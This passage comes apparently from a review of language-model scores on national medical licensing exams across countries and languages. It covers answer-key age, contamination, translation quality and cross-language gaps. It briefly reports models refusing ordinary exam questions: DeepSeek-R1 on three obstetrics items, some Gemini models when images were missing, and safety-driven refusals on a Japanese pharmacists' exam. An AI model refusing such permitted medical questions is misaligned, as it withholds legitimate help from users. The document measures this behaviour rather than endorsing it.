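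Questions with several right answers are also often removed, as in KorMedMCQA. They remain in CMExam, where they make up 3.2% of questions, and in TCMQA, where they make up 6.2%. In Japan they are more common in the exams for dentists and pharmacists than in those for doctors and nurses, according to Liu. A question that asks for two of five options has ten possible answers, so blind guessing succeeds 10% of the time, compared with 20% when only one option is right. A candidate who knows only one of the two answers gets no credit. Removing these questions therefore makes an exam easier, by an amount that varies between professions.

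Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each mainland question in MedQA. If one of the four original wrong options was what an American doctor would do, it had a one in four chance of being deleted. A model can't choose a missing option, so the set will undercount US-default answers, and some local items will be easier. The original project had nothing to do with American habits, and the deletions make the set a poor choice for studying them. MLEC-QA and CMExam, which have five options, are better for researchers who want the full choice of wrong answers.

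### Old questions and withdrawn answers

The correct answer to an exam question can go out of date, and many sets include questions more than a decade old. MLEC-QA, for example, has questions from 2006. Li and colleagues removed duplicates and questions with missing options, but they don't describe checking for answers that later guidelines overturned.

Outdated answer keys could make a model look biased toward American practice when it isn't. Suppose the key to a 2008 Chinese exam gives an older treatment, and Chinese guidelines have since adopted the one American doctors already used. A model that recommends the newer treatment gets the question wrong and appears to prefer American practice, even though its answer matches current Chinese guidelines. To rule this out, someone would have to compare the key with current guidelines, or at least check whether the apparently American answers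 cluster in the older exams.

Grzybowski and colleagues took more care than most to avoid flawed or outdated questions. They dropped the questions that Polish examiners had annulled and, for the specialist exams, used the latest exam in each field to keep the answers as current as possible. They ignored the anonymous comments on questions on the examination center's website, which might have revealed more outdated answers, because many were unprofessional.

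The researchers report annulled questions and image questions as a single figure, 436, so the number of outdated answers is unclear. The LEK questions go back to 2008, but those from 2016 to 2020 are missing because the researchers couldn't find the exam papers. An old question stays in unless the examiners flagged it. Another 212 specialist exams from 2021 and 2022 are missing because the files were scans with no text layer, and the researchers judged them too much trouble to convert.

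The Japanese ministry also withdraws questions. Xun and colleagues excluded 93 of their recent test questions, under 1%, because the ministry had withdrawn them or had published no usable answer. These withdrawals mostly concern questions that were faulty or ambiguous when the exam was given, so they don't remove questions that were sound in 2005 but are wrong now. For scoring, Xun and colleagues used only the five most recent years available for each profession, which avoids much of this problem.

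### Countries and languages with few questions

Questions are plentiful in Chinese and Japanese and fairly plentiful in Polish, Korean and Vietnamese. There are fewer elsewhere. Hertzberg and Lokrantz published MedQA-SWE, a Swedish set, in 2024. *WorldMedQA-V* (Matos, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has only 568 questions from four countries, including image questions from Brazil's exam for doctors with foreign degrees and from an Israeli exam for residents. Choi and colleagues mention PerMed-MM, a Persian set with images.

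In October 2024, Matos and colleagues counted existing sets from seven countries in six languages, all in Asia, Europe or North America. They describe Africa, North and Central America, Oceania and much of Asia as underrepresented in their own collection. They also list the Polish questions as not publicly available, but Grzybowski and colleagues released theirs soon afterwards. Before building the Vietnamese set, Nguyen and colleagues found no standard effort to test models on local medicine in Southeast Asia.

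National exams are written in the language in which doctors train, so adding more of them would not fill every gap. India's MedMCQA is in English, although many Indian patients would describe their symptoms to a chatbot in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. The set can test whether a model knows what Indian examiners expect, but not whether it does worse in Hindi than in English. Exams have the same limit in any country that teaches medicine in a language many of its patients don't speak at home, and researchers would have to translate the questions or write new ones.

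## Scores on the original exams, 2023 to 2026

Language models began to pass national medical exams in 2023. *Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Japanese Medical Licensing Examination* (Takagi, Watari and colleagues, 2023) reports how two OpenAI models scored on the text questions from the February 2023 exam. GPT-3.5, which had already passed the American exam, failed with 50.8%. GPT-4 passed with 79.9%, five points below the average candidate's score. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* (Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 answered 87% of the questions on Spain's 2022 exam correctly.

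Much of the evidence that models do worse on national exams dates from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have made those results outdated.

### Passing the average candidate

In 2024 models overtook the average candidate on some exams but not others. Grzybowski and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on the Polish sets, and it scored 89.4% on the doctors' LEK, 75.6% on the dentists' LDEK and 75.4% on the specialist exams. On the four latest LEK exams it scored 176 to 184 out of 200, above the candidate averages of 161 to 166. On the dentists' exams from the same sessions it scored 136 to 144, below the candidate averages of 148 to 156.

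The doctors' and dentists' exams have the same language, format and examination center, and the same number of questions on law, certification and public health. Weakness in Polish or Polish law can't easily explain the 14-point difference between them, so GPT-4o was presumably weaker in dentistry than in medicine. If changing the profession can move a score by 14 points, a seven-point gap between two countries' exams could come from a different mix of subjects.

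Scores varied even more on the specialist exams. GPT-4o beat at least half of the human candidates in about 63% of 68 specialties. It outscored every candidate in thoracic surgery and came last in audiology and phoniatrics (hearing and voice disorders), though only six people had taken the first exam and nine the second. Across all models tested, orthodontics was most often among the weakest subjects and laboratory diagnostics among the strongest.

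Benito and colleagues tested language models on 176 text questions from Spain's January 2025 exam for doctors. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, got 92.6% right and GPT-4o got 89.8%. Both were far ahead of the average candidate, who got 56.6%.

That comparison probably favors the models. The candidates' figure comes from 5,066 answer sheets that people voluntarily submitted to a preparation academy's website. The Spanish exam deducts marks for wrong answers, so a candidate who is unsure may leave a question blank, while the models faced no penalty. A panel of the academy's specialist teachers, who could consult textbooks, scored 94.3%. The difference between the panel and either model was small enough to be due to chance.

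### What 120 pooled results say about language

*Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) combines 120 results from 41 studies published up to June 2025. It reports covering ten exams in nine languages, but its table lists 14 exams in eight languages, even with Traditional Chinese counted separately.

Scores depended most on the model's generation. GPT-3.5 averaged 56.3%, GPT-4 82.7% and GPT-4o 89.4%. The highest figure, 95.4% for o1, comes from two studies of the American exam, so it does not measure o1's performance on other countries' exams.

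Kasagga and colleagues then estimated how much the language changed accuracy for a given model, and in a separate calculation how much the exam did. The two sets of estimates are nearly the same:

| Language, compared with English | Exam, compared with the USMLE |
|---|---|
| Chinese: −8.0 points | Chinese exam: −7.7 points |
| Japanese: −7.2 points | Japanese exam: −7.3 points |
| German: +6.7 points | German exam: +7.1 points |

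Every result in Japanese comes from the Japanese exam and every result in German from the German one, so it's impossible to tell from the calculation whether the Japanese language or the Japanese exam lowered the models' scores by seven points. Kasagga and colleagues suggest that Chinese and Japanese scripts are harder for models to process, or that training data contain too little text in them. But differences in the exams' content and difficulty would produce the same numbers.

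Other results in the analysis suggest that language isn't the whole explanation. Peru's and Chile's exams are both in Spanish, but models scored 7.5 points higher on Peru's than on the American exam and no differently on Chile's. Models did worst on Iran's exam, almost 15 points below the American one, even though the only study of it had translated the questions into English. The paper's conclusion that models did better on English-language exams doesn't fit its figures for Germany and Peru.

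The analysis also uses a single fixed effect for each language across all models. If Japanese lowered GPT-3.5's score by fifteen points and GPT-4o's by two, the estimate would fall somewhere in between, and readers couldn't see that the gap had nearly closed. The reviewers graded every study for bias, but none of their four criteria covered whether the questions had been online before the model was trained.

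### Chinese and American models on the Chinese exam

A low score on the Chinese exam might only mean that the exam is hard for any model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models*, found otherwise. They put the 600 questions of the 2021 exam to models from both countries through their ordinary chat pages:

| Model | Developer | Accuracy |
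|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 96.0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | Baidu (China) | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 93.0% |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba (China) | 92.5% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI (US) | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI (US) | 75.3% |
| o1 pro | OpenAI (US) | 75.0% |

All seven met the 60% pass mark. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer three obstetrics and gynecology questions, which Wang and colleagues left out of its score. Counting them as wrong lowers the score only to 95.5%.

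Every model was given the same questions in the same language, so exam difficulty can't explain the 20-point gap between OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models. More reasoning didn't close the gap, since o1 pro did no better than GPT-4o. The OpenAI models' answers also matched one another much more than they matched DeepSeek's. The gap looks more like the result of something missing from OpenAI's training data than of reasoning errors.

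It is less clear what was missing. Wang and colleagues guess that Chinese makes up under 5% of OpenAI's training text and over 40% of DeepSeek's, but neither company has published its figure. They noticed that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often referred to textbooks from the People's Medical Publishing House, which the examiners treat as the final authority on disputed questions. Disease frequency may matter too. Tuberculosis is about 13 times as common in China as in the United States, and it came up in 51 of the 600 questions.

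A third possibility is that the Chinese models were trained on the exam. It was more than three years old, and Wang and colleagues took the questions from a 2024 book of past papers with explanations. Chinese companies seem more likely than American ones to have such material in their training data. The study does not list this possibility among its limitations.

Scores for American models also vary between studies. Wang and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-4o got 84.9% on the Chinese exam, nearly ten points more than in their own. Differences in the exam year, the prompts or the model version could explain the gap.

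### Near the maximum in 2026

Hospitals that can't send patient data outside need models they can run themselves. In *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) compared three Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, for Hokkaido University Hospital. One test was Japan's February 2026 medical licensing exam, which is scored out of 500 points.

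With reasoning switched on, GLM-5.1 scored 481 out of 500, Kimi K2.6 scored 480 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 475. Kimi, which the hospital chose, got 191 of 200 points on the required questions and 289 of 300 on the rest; the passing scores were 160 and 224. The best cloud models on a public leaderboard with the same scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 493.

Only Kimi received the images, yet GLM-5.1 scored one point higher overall. On the questions without images, Kimi scored 369 points, and GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek each scored 370. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 111 points on the image questions for Kimi, 111 for GLM-5.1 and 105 for DeepSeek. Either many image questions can be answered from their text alone, or Kimi made poor use of the images.

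Results from Spain are similar. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 839 valid questions from the January 2026 exams for doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists. They ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with a neutral prompt and an expert one, for 12 configurations in total. The best configuration scored 94.8%.

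These exams are close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too near the maximum for a test to separate them. All 12 configurations answered the same 668 of 828 comparable questions correctly, so only the other 160 could separate them. Chance also makes a score of 95% uncertain by about 1.5 points either way on 839 questions, and by about three points on a 200-question exam. *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing four models on a Japanese pharmacists' exam and counting refusals as wrong.

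The highest score achievable in practice may be below 100%. In the January 2025 Spanish exam, the specialists missed 10 of the 176 questions with their books open. Benito and colleagues excluded five more text questions because the ministry had accepted objections to them. GPT-4o gave the expected answer to all five, and the specialists to only two. Five questions are too few to establish much, but a model can evidently give the examiners' expected answer even when objections to the question have been accepted.

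Language, Spanish standards of care and a tendency to follow American practice together lowered the best configuration's 2026 score by at most 5.2 points. But a high total score doesn't show that a model can answer questions about local medicine. If ten questions in a 200-question exam depended on the country, a model could miss all ten and still score 95%.

### Whether a model's score means what a doctor's score means

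Examiners license candidates who answer enough questions correctly because people who know what the exam tests tend to know other things too. A candidate who gets the hard questions right has usually mastered the easy ones, including those not on the exam. García-Hidalgo and colleagues checked whether the questions that people find hard are also hard for models.

The questions were ranked from easy to hard twice, once by the share of candidates who answered correctly and once by the share of the 12 configurations that did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 would mean that one order did not help predict the other.

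A correlation below 1 was inevitable, because the models tied at 100% on four-fifths of the questions. To see how much this mattered, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that find the same things hard as people do but are better at everything. In the simplest version, the odds of a right answer are higher by the same factor on every question:

model's odds of a right answer = k × candidates' odds of a right answer

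If k were 20, the models would have a 95% chance of correctly answering a question that half the candidates get right, and an 83% chance on one that a fifth of candidates get right. García-Hidalgo and colleagues set this advantage, k, so that the simulated models matched the real ones' average score. The simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63, with a range of 0.59 to 0.66, so the real models' pattern differs from that of a very good candidate by more than the ties can explain.

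A score of 95% therefore supports different conclusions about a doctor and a model. The questions a doctor gets wrong are probably hard ones. A model may miss questions that most candidates find easy, so its success on hard questions is weaker evidence than a doctor's that it can answer simpler ones. The study did not test how either would treat patients.

The correlation of 0.40 is tentative. The 12 configurations come from only two companies, and each ran once. Other choices of panel gave correlations from 0.31 to 0.40. The models also received the 34 image questions from the nurses' and pharmacists' exams without the images, which made those questions harder for them than for candidates who could see the images. Since the models disagreed or failed on only 160 questions, the image questions could explain a fair part of the mismatch between what models and candidates find difficult.

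The models' wrong answers looked similar to the candidates'. In 672 errors, the models picked the wrong option most popular with candidates about as often as candidates who missed the question did. García-Hidalgo and colleagues didn't check which wrong options match American practice, but they tested whether superficial clues could explain the high scores. A program that used features such as the length and position of the options got 34.4%, no better than always choosing the longest option, which got 34.6%. Both scores are above the 25% expected from guessing but far below 95%.

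### Questions that were online before the models

Most of these exams are online with their official answers, and so are the Polish question banks that have supplied most of the questions on the LEK and LDEK since 2022. A model whose training data included the banks might score higher on the LEK and LDEK exams held since then, as candidates have.

GPT-4o doesn't seem to have benefited from the public question bank. It scored roughly 90% on the four LEK exams from autumn 2022 to spring 2024, about the same as its 89.4% over all 22 exams going back to 2008. On the dentists' exams it scored about 70% on the recent four and 75.6% overall. Contamination is still possible, because the older papers and their answer keys are also online and may have raised both the recent and overall scores. The people GPT-4o outscored on the LEK had the advantage of the question bank.

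Exams held after a model's release offer a better test. Open-weight models are especially useful here. A company can update a cloud model without changing its name, but a downloaded file stays as it was. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, two months before the Japanese exam, whereas Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 came out in April 2026 and could have seen it. All three could have seen the 2025 exam. Enda and colleagues' scores, in points out of 500, allow a rough comparison:

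| Model | 2025 exam, with reasoning | 2026 exam, with reasoning | 2025 exam, without reasoning | 2026 exam, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 478 | 475 | 440 | 458 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 474 | 480 | 453 | 472 |
| GLM-5.1 | 478 | 481 | 442 | 456 |

With reasoning, DeepSeek scored only three points lower on the 2026 exam, which can't have been in its training data, than on the earlier one. One exam may be easier than the other, so the change in the other models' scores provides a check. If Kimi and GLM had memorized the 2026 questions, they should have gained more than DeepSeek between the two years. With reasoning they did, by six to nine points, which is under 2% of the total. Without reasoning, DeepSeek gained 18 points, compared with 14 for GLM and 19 for Kimi. Memorization of the 2026 exam therefore contributed little, if anything, to these scores.

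The same models got only 89% to 92% of the points on Japanese exams from 2018 to 2022, which had been public for years. If contamination alone explained the difference, the models would have scored higher on these older exams than on the newer ones. The older exams may have been harder for the models, or some answers in the exam keys may have gone out of date.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues warn that the January 2026 date of the exams doesn't prove that the models had never seen the questions or similar ones. Examiners ask about the same diseases every year, so a model trained on twenty years of past papers has an advantage on the next one. Students who study past papers also have this advantage, which makes it hard to distinguish contamination from preparation.

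A clean total also doesn't show why a model lost points. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 475 on the 2026 exam, losing 25 points. It may have lost some because it never received some pictures, some because it misread a Japanese sentence or got a rule about public health centres wrong, and some because it chose a treatment that an American doctor would have chosen.

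## The same questions asked in two languages

For 13 sittings of the LEK, Poland's licensing exam for doctors, the same questions are public in Polish and in official English translations, about 2,500 in all. Grzybowski and colleagues gave both versions to 16 models. Seven of them illustrate how much the language gap varies:

| Model | LEK in Polish | LEK in English | English minus Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
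| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.92% | 67.73% | +15.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.25% | 64.69% | +13.44 |
| Mistral Large | 76.75% | 82.40% | +5.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.87% | 81.93% | +5.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.94% | 82.60% | +1.66 |
| GPT-4o | 89.96% | 88.69% | −1.27 |
| Bielik 11B | 62.36% | 56.98% | −5.38 |

Small general-purpose models scored much lower in Polish than in English, with the largest drops of any models. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, passed all 13 exams in English but only one in Polish, because the pass mark of 56% lies between its scores in the two languages. The 70-billion-parameter version scored less than two points lower in Polish, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher. Bielik, which its developers trained specifically for Polish, scored five points higher in Polish, so the gap depends more on a model's training than on any difficulty of the language itself.

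A model can score nearly the same in two languages yet get many questions right in only one of them. GPT-4o answered 4.1% of the questions correctly only in Polish and 2.8% only in English, a total of about one question in 14. For Llama 3.1 70B, the total was one in eight. Some of these differences probably have little to do with language, since a model with low confidence in an answer may change it whenever the wording changes. Testing the models on reworded Polish questions would measure how often that happens without a change of language.

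Most of GPT-4o's errors were the same in both languages. It missed 10% of the questions in Polish and answered fewer than three in ten of those correctly in English. When it was wrong in both languages, it chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, whereas independent random guesses would match about a quarter of the time. An error repeated in English could come from a gap in the model's knowledge, a tempting distractor, a habit of following American practice or an outdated answer key, but not from weak Polish.

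### How much of the gap is language

The Polish scores make it possible to apply the earlier formula, which splits the gap between MedQA and a local exam into a difference between the exams in English and a language gap. Kweon and colleagues report MedQA scores of 63.32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 79.42% for the 70B version. Combining them with the scores on Poland's exams for doctors and dentists gives, in percentage points:

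| Model and exam | MedQA minus exam in Polish | MedQA minus exam in English | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, doctors | 12.07 | −1.37 | 13.44 |
| 70B, doctors | −1.52 | −3.18 | 1.66 |
| 8B, dentists | 22.26 | 15.61 | 6.65 |
| 70B, dentists | 17.67 | 16.25 | 1.42 |

The small model scored 12 points lower on the doctors' exam (LEK) in Polish than on MedQA. Language accounts for the entire gap, because the model did slightly better on the LEK in English than on MedQA. The larger model scored higher on the LEK than on MedQA even in Polish.

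The dentists' exam gives a very different result. The 70B model scored almost 18 points lower on it than on MedQA, and translating the questions closes less than a tenth of that gap. The rest presumably comes mostly from the dental subject matter, as with GPT-4o's lower score on this exam, though someone who saw only the Polish-language score might have attributed the whole gap to the model's Polish.

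These figures are only illustrative, because the MedQA scores come from a different team. Kweon and colleagues put five solved questions in the prompt for their Korean exams, while Grzybowski and colleagues gave none and ended their prompt with the sample reply that later coincided with a collapse in a newer model's English scores. The Llama results show no such collapse, but the prompt could have distorted them less visibly. Guessing is also easier on MedQA, because its questions have four options and the LEK's have five.

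A value near zero in the middle column doesn't rule out problems with Polish medicine either. If a model lost five points on Polish law but gained six because the clinical questions were easier than MedQA's, the column would show −1.

### Image questions from four countries

Matos and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 568 questions with images from Brazil, Israel, Japan and Spain. Clinicians from each country checked the English translations. GPT-4o scored 58% on the Israeli questions in Hebrew and 63% in English, enough to turn a fail into a pass. But it did better in the original language than in English on the Brazilian questions (75% against 67%) and the Japanese questions (88% in Japanese).

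With an average of 142 questions per country, five points is about seven questions, so the Hebrew result is weak evidence on its own. Matos and colleagues suggest that models are trained on too little Hebrew. That is plausible, but models also tended to score lower on the Israeli questions than on other countries' questions when all were in English, so the exam's difficulty or content must have contributed.

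The team didn't translate the text inside images for the English versions, which might have lowered the scores on them. This probably mattered little for GPT-4o, because removing the images typically changed its accuracy by only one to three points, much less than the eight-point difference between Portuguese and English.

Refusals can also look like a language effect. Some Gemini models declined to answer certain questions when the image was missing. On the Spanish questions, the chance-corrected agreement between Gemini 1.5 Pro's Spanish and English answers was 16% without images and 69% with them. If a model refuses a question in one language and answers it in the other, the difference may be unrelated to its medical knowledge or its Spanish.

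### Chinese exams in English

In *Performance benchmarking of LLMs on Chinese national medical licensing education*, Tang, Chen and Wang (2026) tested six models on 198 questions from China's licensing exam and their English counterparts. They found no overall effect of language, but the models did better on basic knowledge than on patient cases or questions that required combining information.

However, averaging over several models can hide opposite effects if Chinese models do better in Chinese and American models do better in English. Tang and colleagues describe three Chinese models as especially stable because their scores in the two languages differed by less than 5%. But 5% of 198 questions is about ten, and only nine percentage points separated the best model from the worst.

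China's promotion exam for radiation oncologists gives a clearer view of individual models. In November 2025, four models answered 562 practice questions in Chinese and in an English translation by a senior specialist, which a second specialist checked:

| Model | Developer | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Max | Alibaba | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 85.2% | 80.8% |
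| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 82.6% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 75.1% | 76.2% |

Only DeepSeek's change was too large to put down to chance. GPT-5 trailed Qwen by 11 points in Chinese and 7 in English, but the gap shrank mainly because Qwen did worse in English, while GPT-5 gained only one point. Weak Chinese therefore explains little of GPT-5's deficit, and it may not explain much of the 20-point gap between OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models on the licensing exam either. The instructions told the models to answer in line with Chinese practice.

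Easier questions leave less room for a language gap. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, 11 models averaged 93.8% in Chinese and 95.3% in English on 150 questions with two possible answers. That result is reassuring for simple health questions but provides little evidence about specialist exams.

### From German to Zulu

*HealMed* compares more languages, using 1,000 items in English and in eight translations. The project took two years and involved 23 physicians and other medical experts. Two experts for each language corrected machine translations of the items. The tasks included multiple-choice questions and judging whether one medical statement follows from another. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy on these two tasks fell by the following amounts relative to English:

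| Language | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish and Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

The losses in Chinese and Japanese are close to the 8.0 and 7.2 points that Kasagga and colleagues estimated from different exams in different languages. This is some evidence that language contributed to those estimates. But both averages mix strong and weak models, so neither is a good estimate for a current leading model.

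The five proprietary models in HealMed averaged between 79% and 84% across Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while none of the others exceeded 60%. Among the other models, overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how much lower scores were in these three languages than in the remaining six. Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B both scored about 65% overall, but the difference was 26.8 points for Qwen and 9.7 points for Gemma.

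The gap between languages remained in models with extra medical training. HealMed's three medical models lost between 13.6 and 20.8 points in the same comparison. On Poland's LEK, the 8-billion-parameter medical model JSL-MedLlama scored 18 points lower in Polish than in English, a larger gap than that of the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B. Grzybowski and colleagues suggest that medical models may do better in English because their extra training used English medical texts.

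HealMed, like other translated sets, can't show whether a model knows local medical practice. Its multiple-choice questions come from sets such as MedQA and HEAD-QA, and even the Spanish version of a HEAD-QA question is translated back from English.

### Knowledge that appears in only one language

A model may have learned a fact and still fail to use it in another language. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* looks for evidence of this inside Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, an open model. On questions from medical exams in the Arab world, the model scored 50.8% in Arabic and 57.8% on a Google translation into English. Translation errors would probably lower the English score, so the true gap may be larger than seven points.

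Of the questions the model answered correctly in English, it missed 29.6% in Arabic. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) treats this as a sign that the model had the knowledge but couldn't produce it in Arabic. The figure makes the problem look larger than it is. The missed questions are 17% of all questions, and if the two overall scores are right, the model also answered about 10% of all questions correctly only in Arabic. Much of the 17% could be the answer changes that occur whenever an uncertain model sees a new wording.

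The model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, provide better evidence. The researchers estimated the probability of the right answer at each layer. In Arabic, this probability rose to about the English level by the middle of the network, then fell sharply before the output. On questions that the model got wrong in both languages, it stayed flat. This suggests that on some questions the model had the relevant knowledge but lost it before producing an Arabic answer.

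The researchers also copied the model's internal state from the English run into the Arabic run, one layer at a time. Copying at layer 24 closed over 80% of the gap. This result is harder to interpret because the copied state may have included the English answer.

Questions that depend on local knowledge could show the opposite effect, because a model might retrieve Polish rules more easily in Polish. This could explain GPT-4o's slightly higher score in Polish, but so could a poor English translation.

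A model may reason in a different language from that of the question. HealMed examined the written reasoning of HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model, on 15 free-text questions in each of three languages. The model reasoned mostly in Chinese on all 15 Chinese questions. It gave visible reasoning on only seven of the Thai questions, and in all seven it reasoned mostly in English, even when the final answer was in Thai.

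### Two free-text studies that disagree

Multiple-choice questions let a model recognise an answer it might not have produced unaided. Two studies from 2026 removed the answer options and reached nearly opposite conclusions about where English helps.

Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, tested five models on 180 patient vignettes in French and English. Two physicians graded the models' diagnoses and reasoning on an 18-point scale. Four of the models did better in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points, while OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference.

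Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English Benchmarks*, built ClinicalBr from 2,892 Brazilian case reports in Portuguese and English. They tested four models on naming the diagnosis, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and planning treatment. English had a clear advantage only in naming the diagnosis.

| | Bazoge and colleagues | Souza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | Better in English for one of five models | Better in English for all four models, by 7.5 to 12.1 percentage points |
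| Alternative diagnoses | Better in English for three of five models | Better in English for one of four models |
| Scoring | Two physicians | Language models and automatic matching of medical codes |

The difficulty of the cases explains part of the disagreement over final diagnoses. The French vignettes contained everything a doctor needed to make the diagnosis, and o3's diagnoses received full marks about 86% of the time in both languages. On the Brazilian cases, the models named the right diagnosis only 40% to 64% of the time, so language could affect the scores much more. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, whose diagnosis score was higher in English by 0.02 points out of 3 on the French vignettes and by 7.5 percentage points on the Brazilian reports.

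The two studies also measured different things when they scored alternative diagnoses. Bazoge and colleagues asked for a diagnosis and its reasoning, then gave a point if the reasoning included relevant alternatives. GPT-4-Turbo earned the point 78% of the time in English and 65% in French. Souza and colleagues asked for a list of possible diagnoses. A model could easily mention fewer alternatives unprompted in French or Portuguese than in English, but produce an equally good list when asked for one.

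Both scoring methods had weaknesses. The two physicians in the French study agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce on when to award the point for alternatives. In the Brazilian study, a program converted each diagnosis to a medical code and compared the codes with a reference list that another model had written. The list was in Portuguese, so conversion errors could have favored Portuguese answers, because a phrase that appeared in both the answer and the list would get the same wrong code.

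The choice of judge may have affected the Brazilian diagnosis scores too, because a single model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the diagnoses. Souza and colleagues used three language models to judge treatment plans. One of them, Qwen, gave higher scores to plans in Portuguese, but the difference nearly disappeared when they pooled all three judges. If gpt-oss-120b was better at recognising a correct diagnosis in English, some of the gap of 7.5 to 12.1 points would reflect its own abilities rather than those of the models being tested. Doctors could check this by grading a sample of the answers in both languages.

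Souza and colleagues conclude that English helps models retrieve a single answer but not reason about a case. Their tasks don't separate retrieval from reasoning well enough to establish this. Working out a diagnosis from a case report takes reasoning as well as recall, and the treatment task gave the models the diagnosis, so they could skip the step where English had helped. Scores for choosing tests were slightly higher in Portuguese according to the results table, but slightly higher in English for three of the four models according to the text. All these scores were below 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so neither difference means much.

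The French study is better evidence that language can affect written reasoning, but the effect was small. The largest difference, for Llama 3.1 405B, was 5% of the scale. The statistical tests could detect an advantage only in English, not in French. o3 appeared to have no gap, but this is also uncertain because its median score was the maximum of 18 in both languages.

### What a translation changes and what it keeps

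All these comparisons assume that the translation is as clear as the original. Grzybowski and colleagues describe the official Polish and English versions as equivalent, but the examples they print are not always good English. One describes a patient with "obturative lung disease", where an English-speaking doctor would say "obstructive". Another uses "gomphiasis", an obscure word for loose teeth, and misspells "exophthalmos", the term for bulging eyes. A strong model can probably work out what the examiners meant, but wording like this could easily account for GPT-4o scoring 1.3 points lower in English than in Polish.

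HealMed measured the effect of better translations by testing the models before and after the experts corrected the items. Accuracy on the multiple-choice and statement tasks changed, whether up or down, by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. The average loss from English to Thai was only 5.9 points, so in a single comparison the quality of the translation could matter almost as much as the language.

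Part of the change may be due to chance, because each source set contributed only about 100 items per language. The experts also changed just 1.1% of the words in Zulu. They had rated the original machine translations 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy across the eight languages, so a high rating from bilingual doctors evidently doesn't guarantee that a translation won't affect the scores.

A Thai clinician told HealMed's researchers that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation and that doctors simply use the English ones. Spelling out a long chemical name in Thai script can make it harder to understand, because the reader has to reconstruct the English word. A Japanese clinician preferred Japanese terms but kept English for tests and scans such as CT and MRI. These are the views of a few clinicians, but they suggest that a translator who replaces every English term may produce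 a Thai question that is harder than one a Thai doctor would write. The gap between the model's English and Thai scores would then look too large.

Even a perfect translation keeps the local content of the questions. Models did at least as well at diagnosing the 219 tropical cases as the whole collection, although Souza and colleagues had expected them to struggle with diseases that are common in Brazil and scarce in English training text. Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model, scored 7.9 points higher on the tropical cases in Portuguese. These findings may not extend to topics such as Polish medical certificates, which few doctors write about, whereas doctors around the world publish research on dengue and Chagas disease in English.

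The English version of the LEK keeps the questions on Polish rules. When a model gets the same question wrong in both languages, the error doesn't affect the difference between its Polish and English scores. GPT-4o missed 7.2% of the LEK's questions in both languages, or about 14 per exam. Each exam has 25 questions on law, certification and public health, so anywhere from none to all of those 14 errors could concern Polish rules.

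## Whether the American exam predicts results elsewhere

Kweon and colleagues tested whether the language models with the best MedQA scores are also the best at Korean medicine, as a hospital in Seoul might assume when choosing one. They used KorMedMCQA, their set of exam questions for Korean doctors, nurses, pharmacists and dentists. They gave 59 models its test questions and MedQA's English questions, then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on both.

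| Model | KorMedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| o1-mini | 82.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.3% | 79.4% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 55.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The average Korean candidate scored 77.1%, and nine of the 59 models did better. A hospital that chose by MedQA score would pick o1-mini over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores seven points lower on MedQA but four points higher on the Korean exams. The two models are level on the Korean doctors' exam, so Claude's lead comes from the exams for the other three professions.

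### Comparing the order of the models

Kweon and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and compares only the models' places:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

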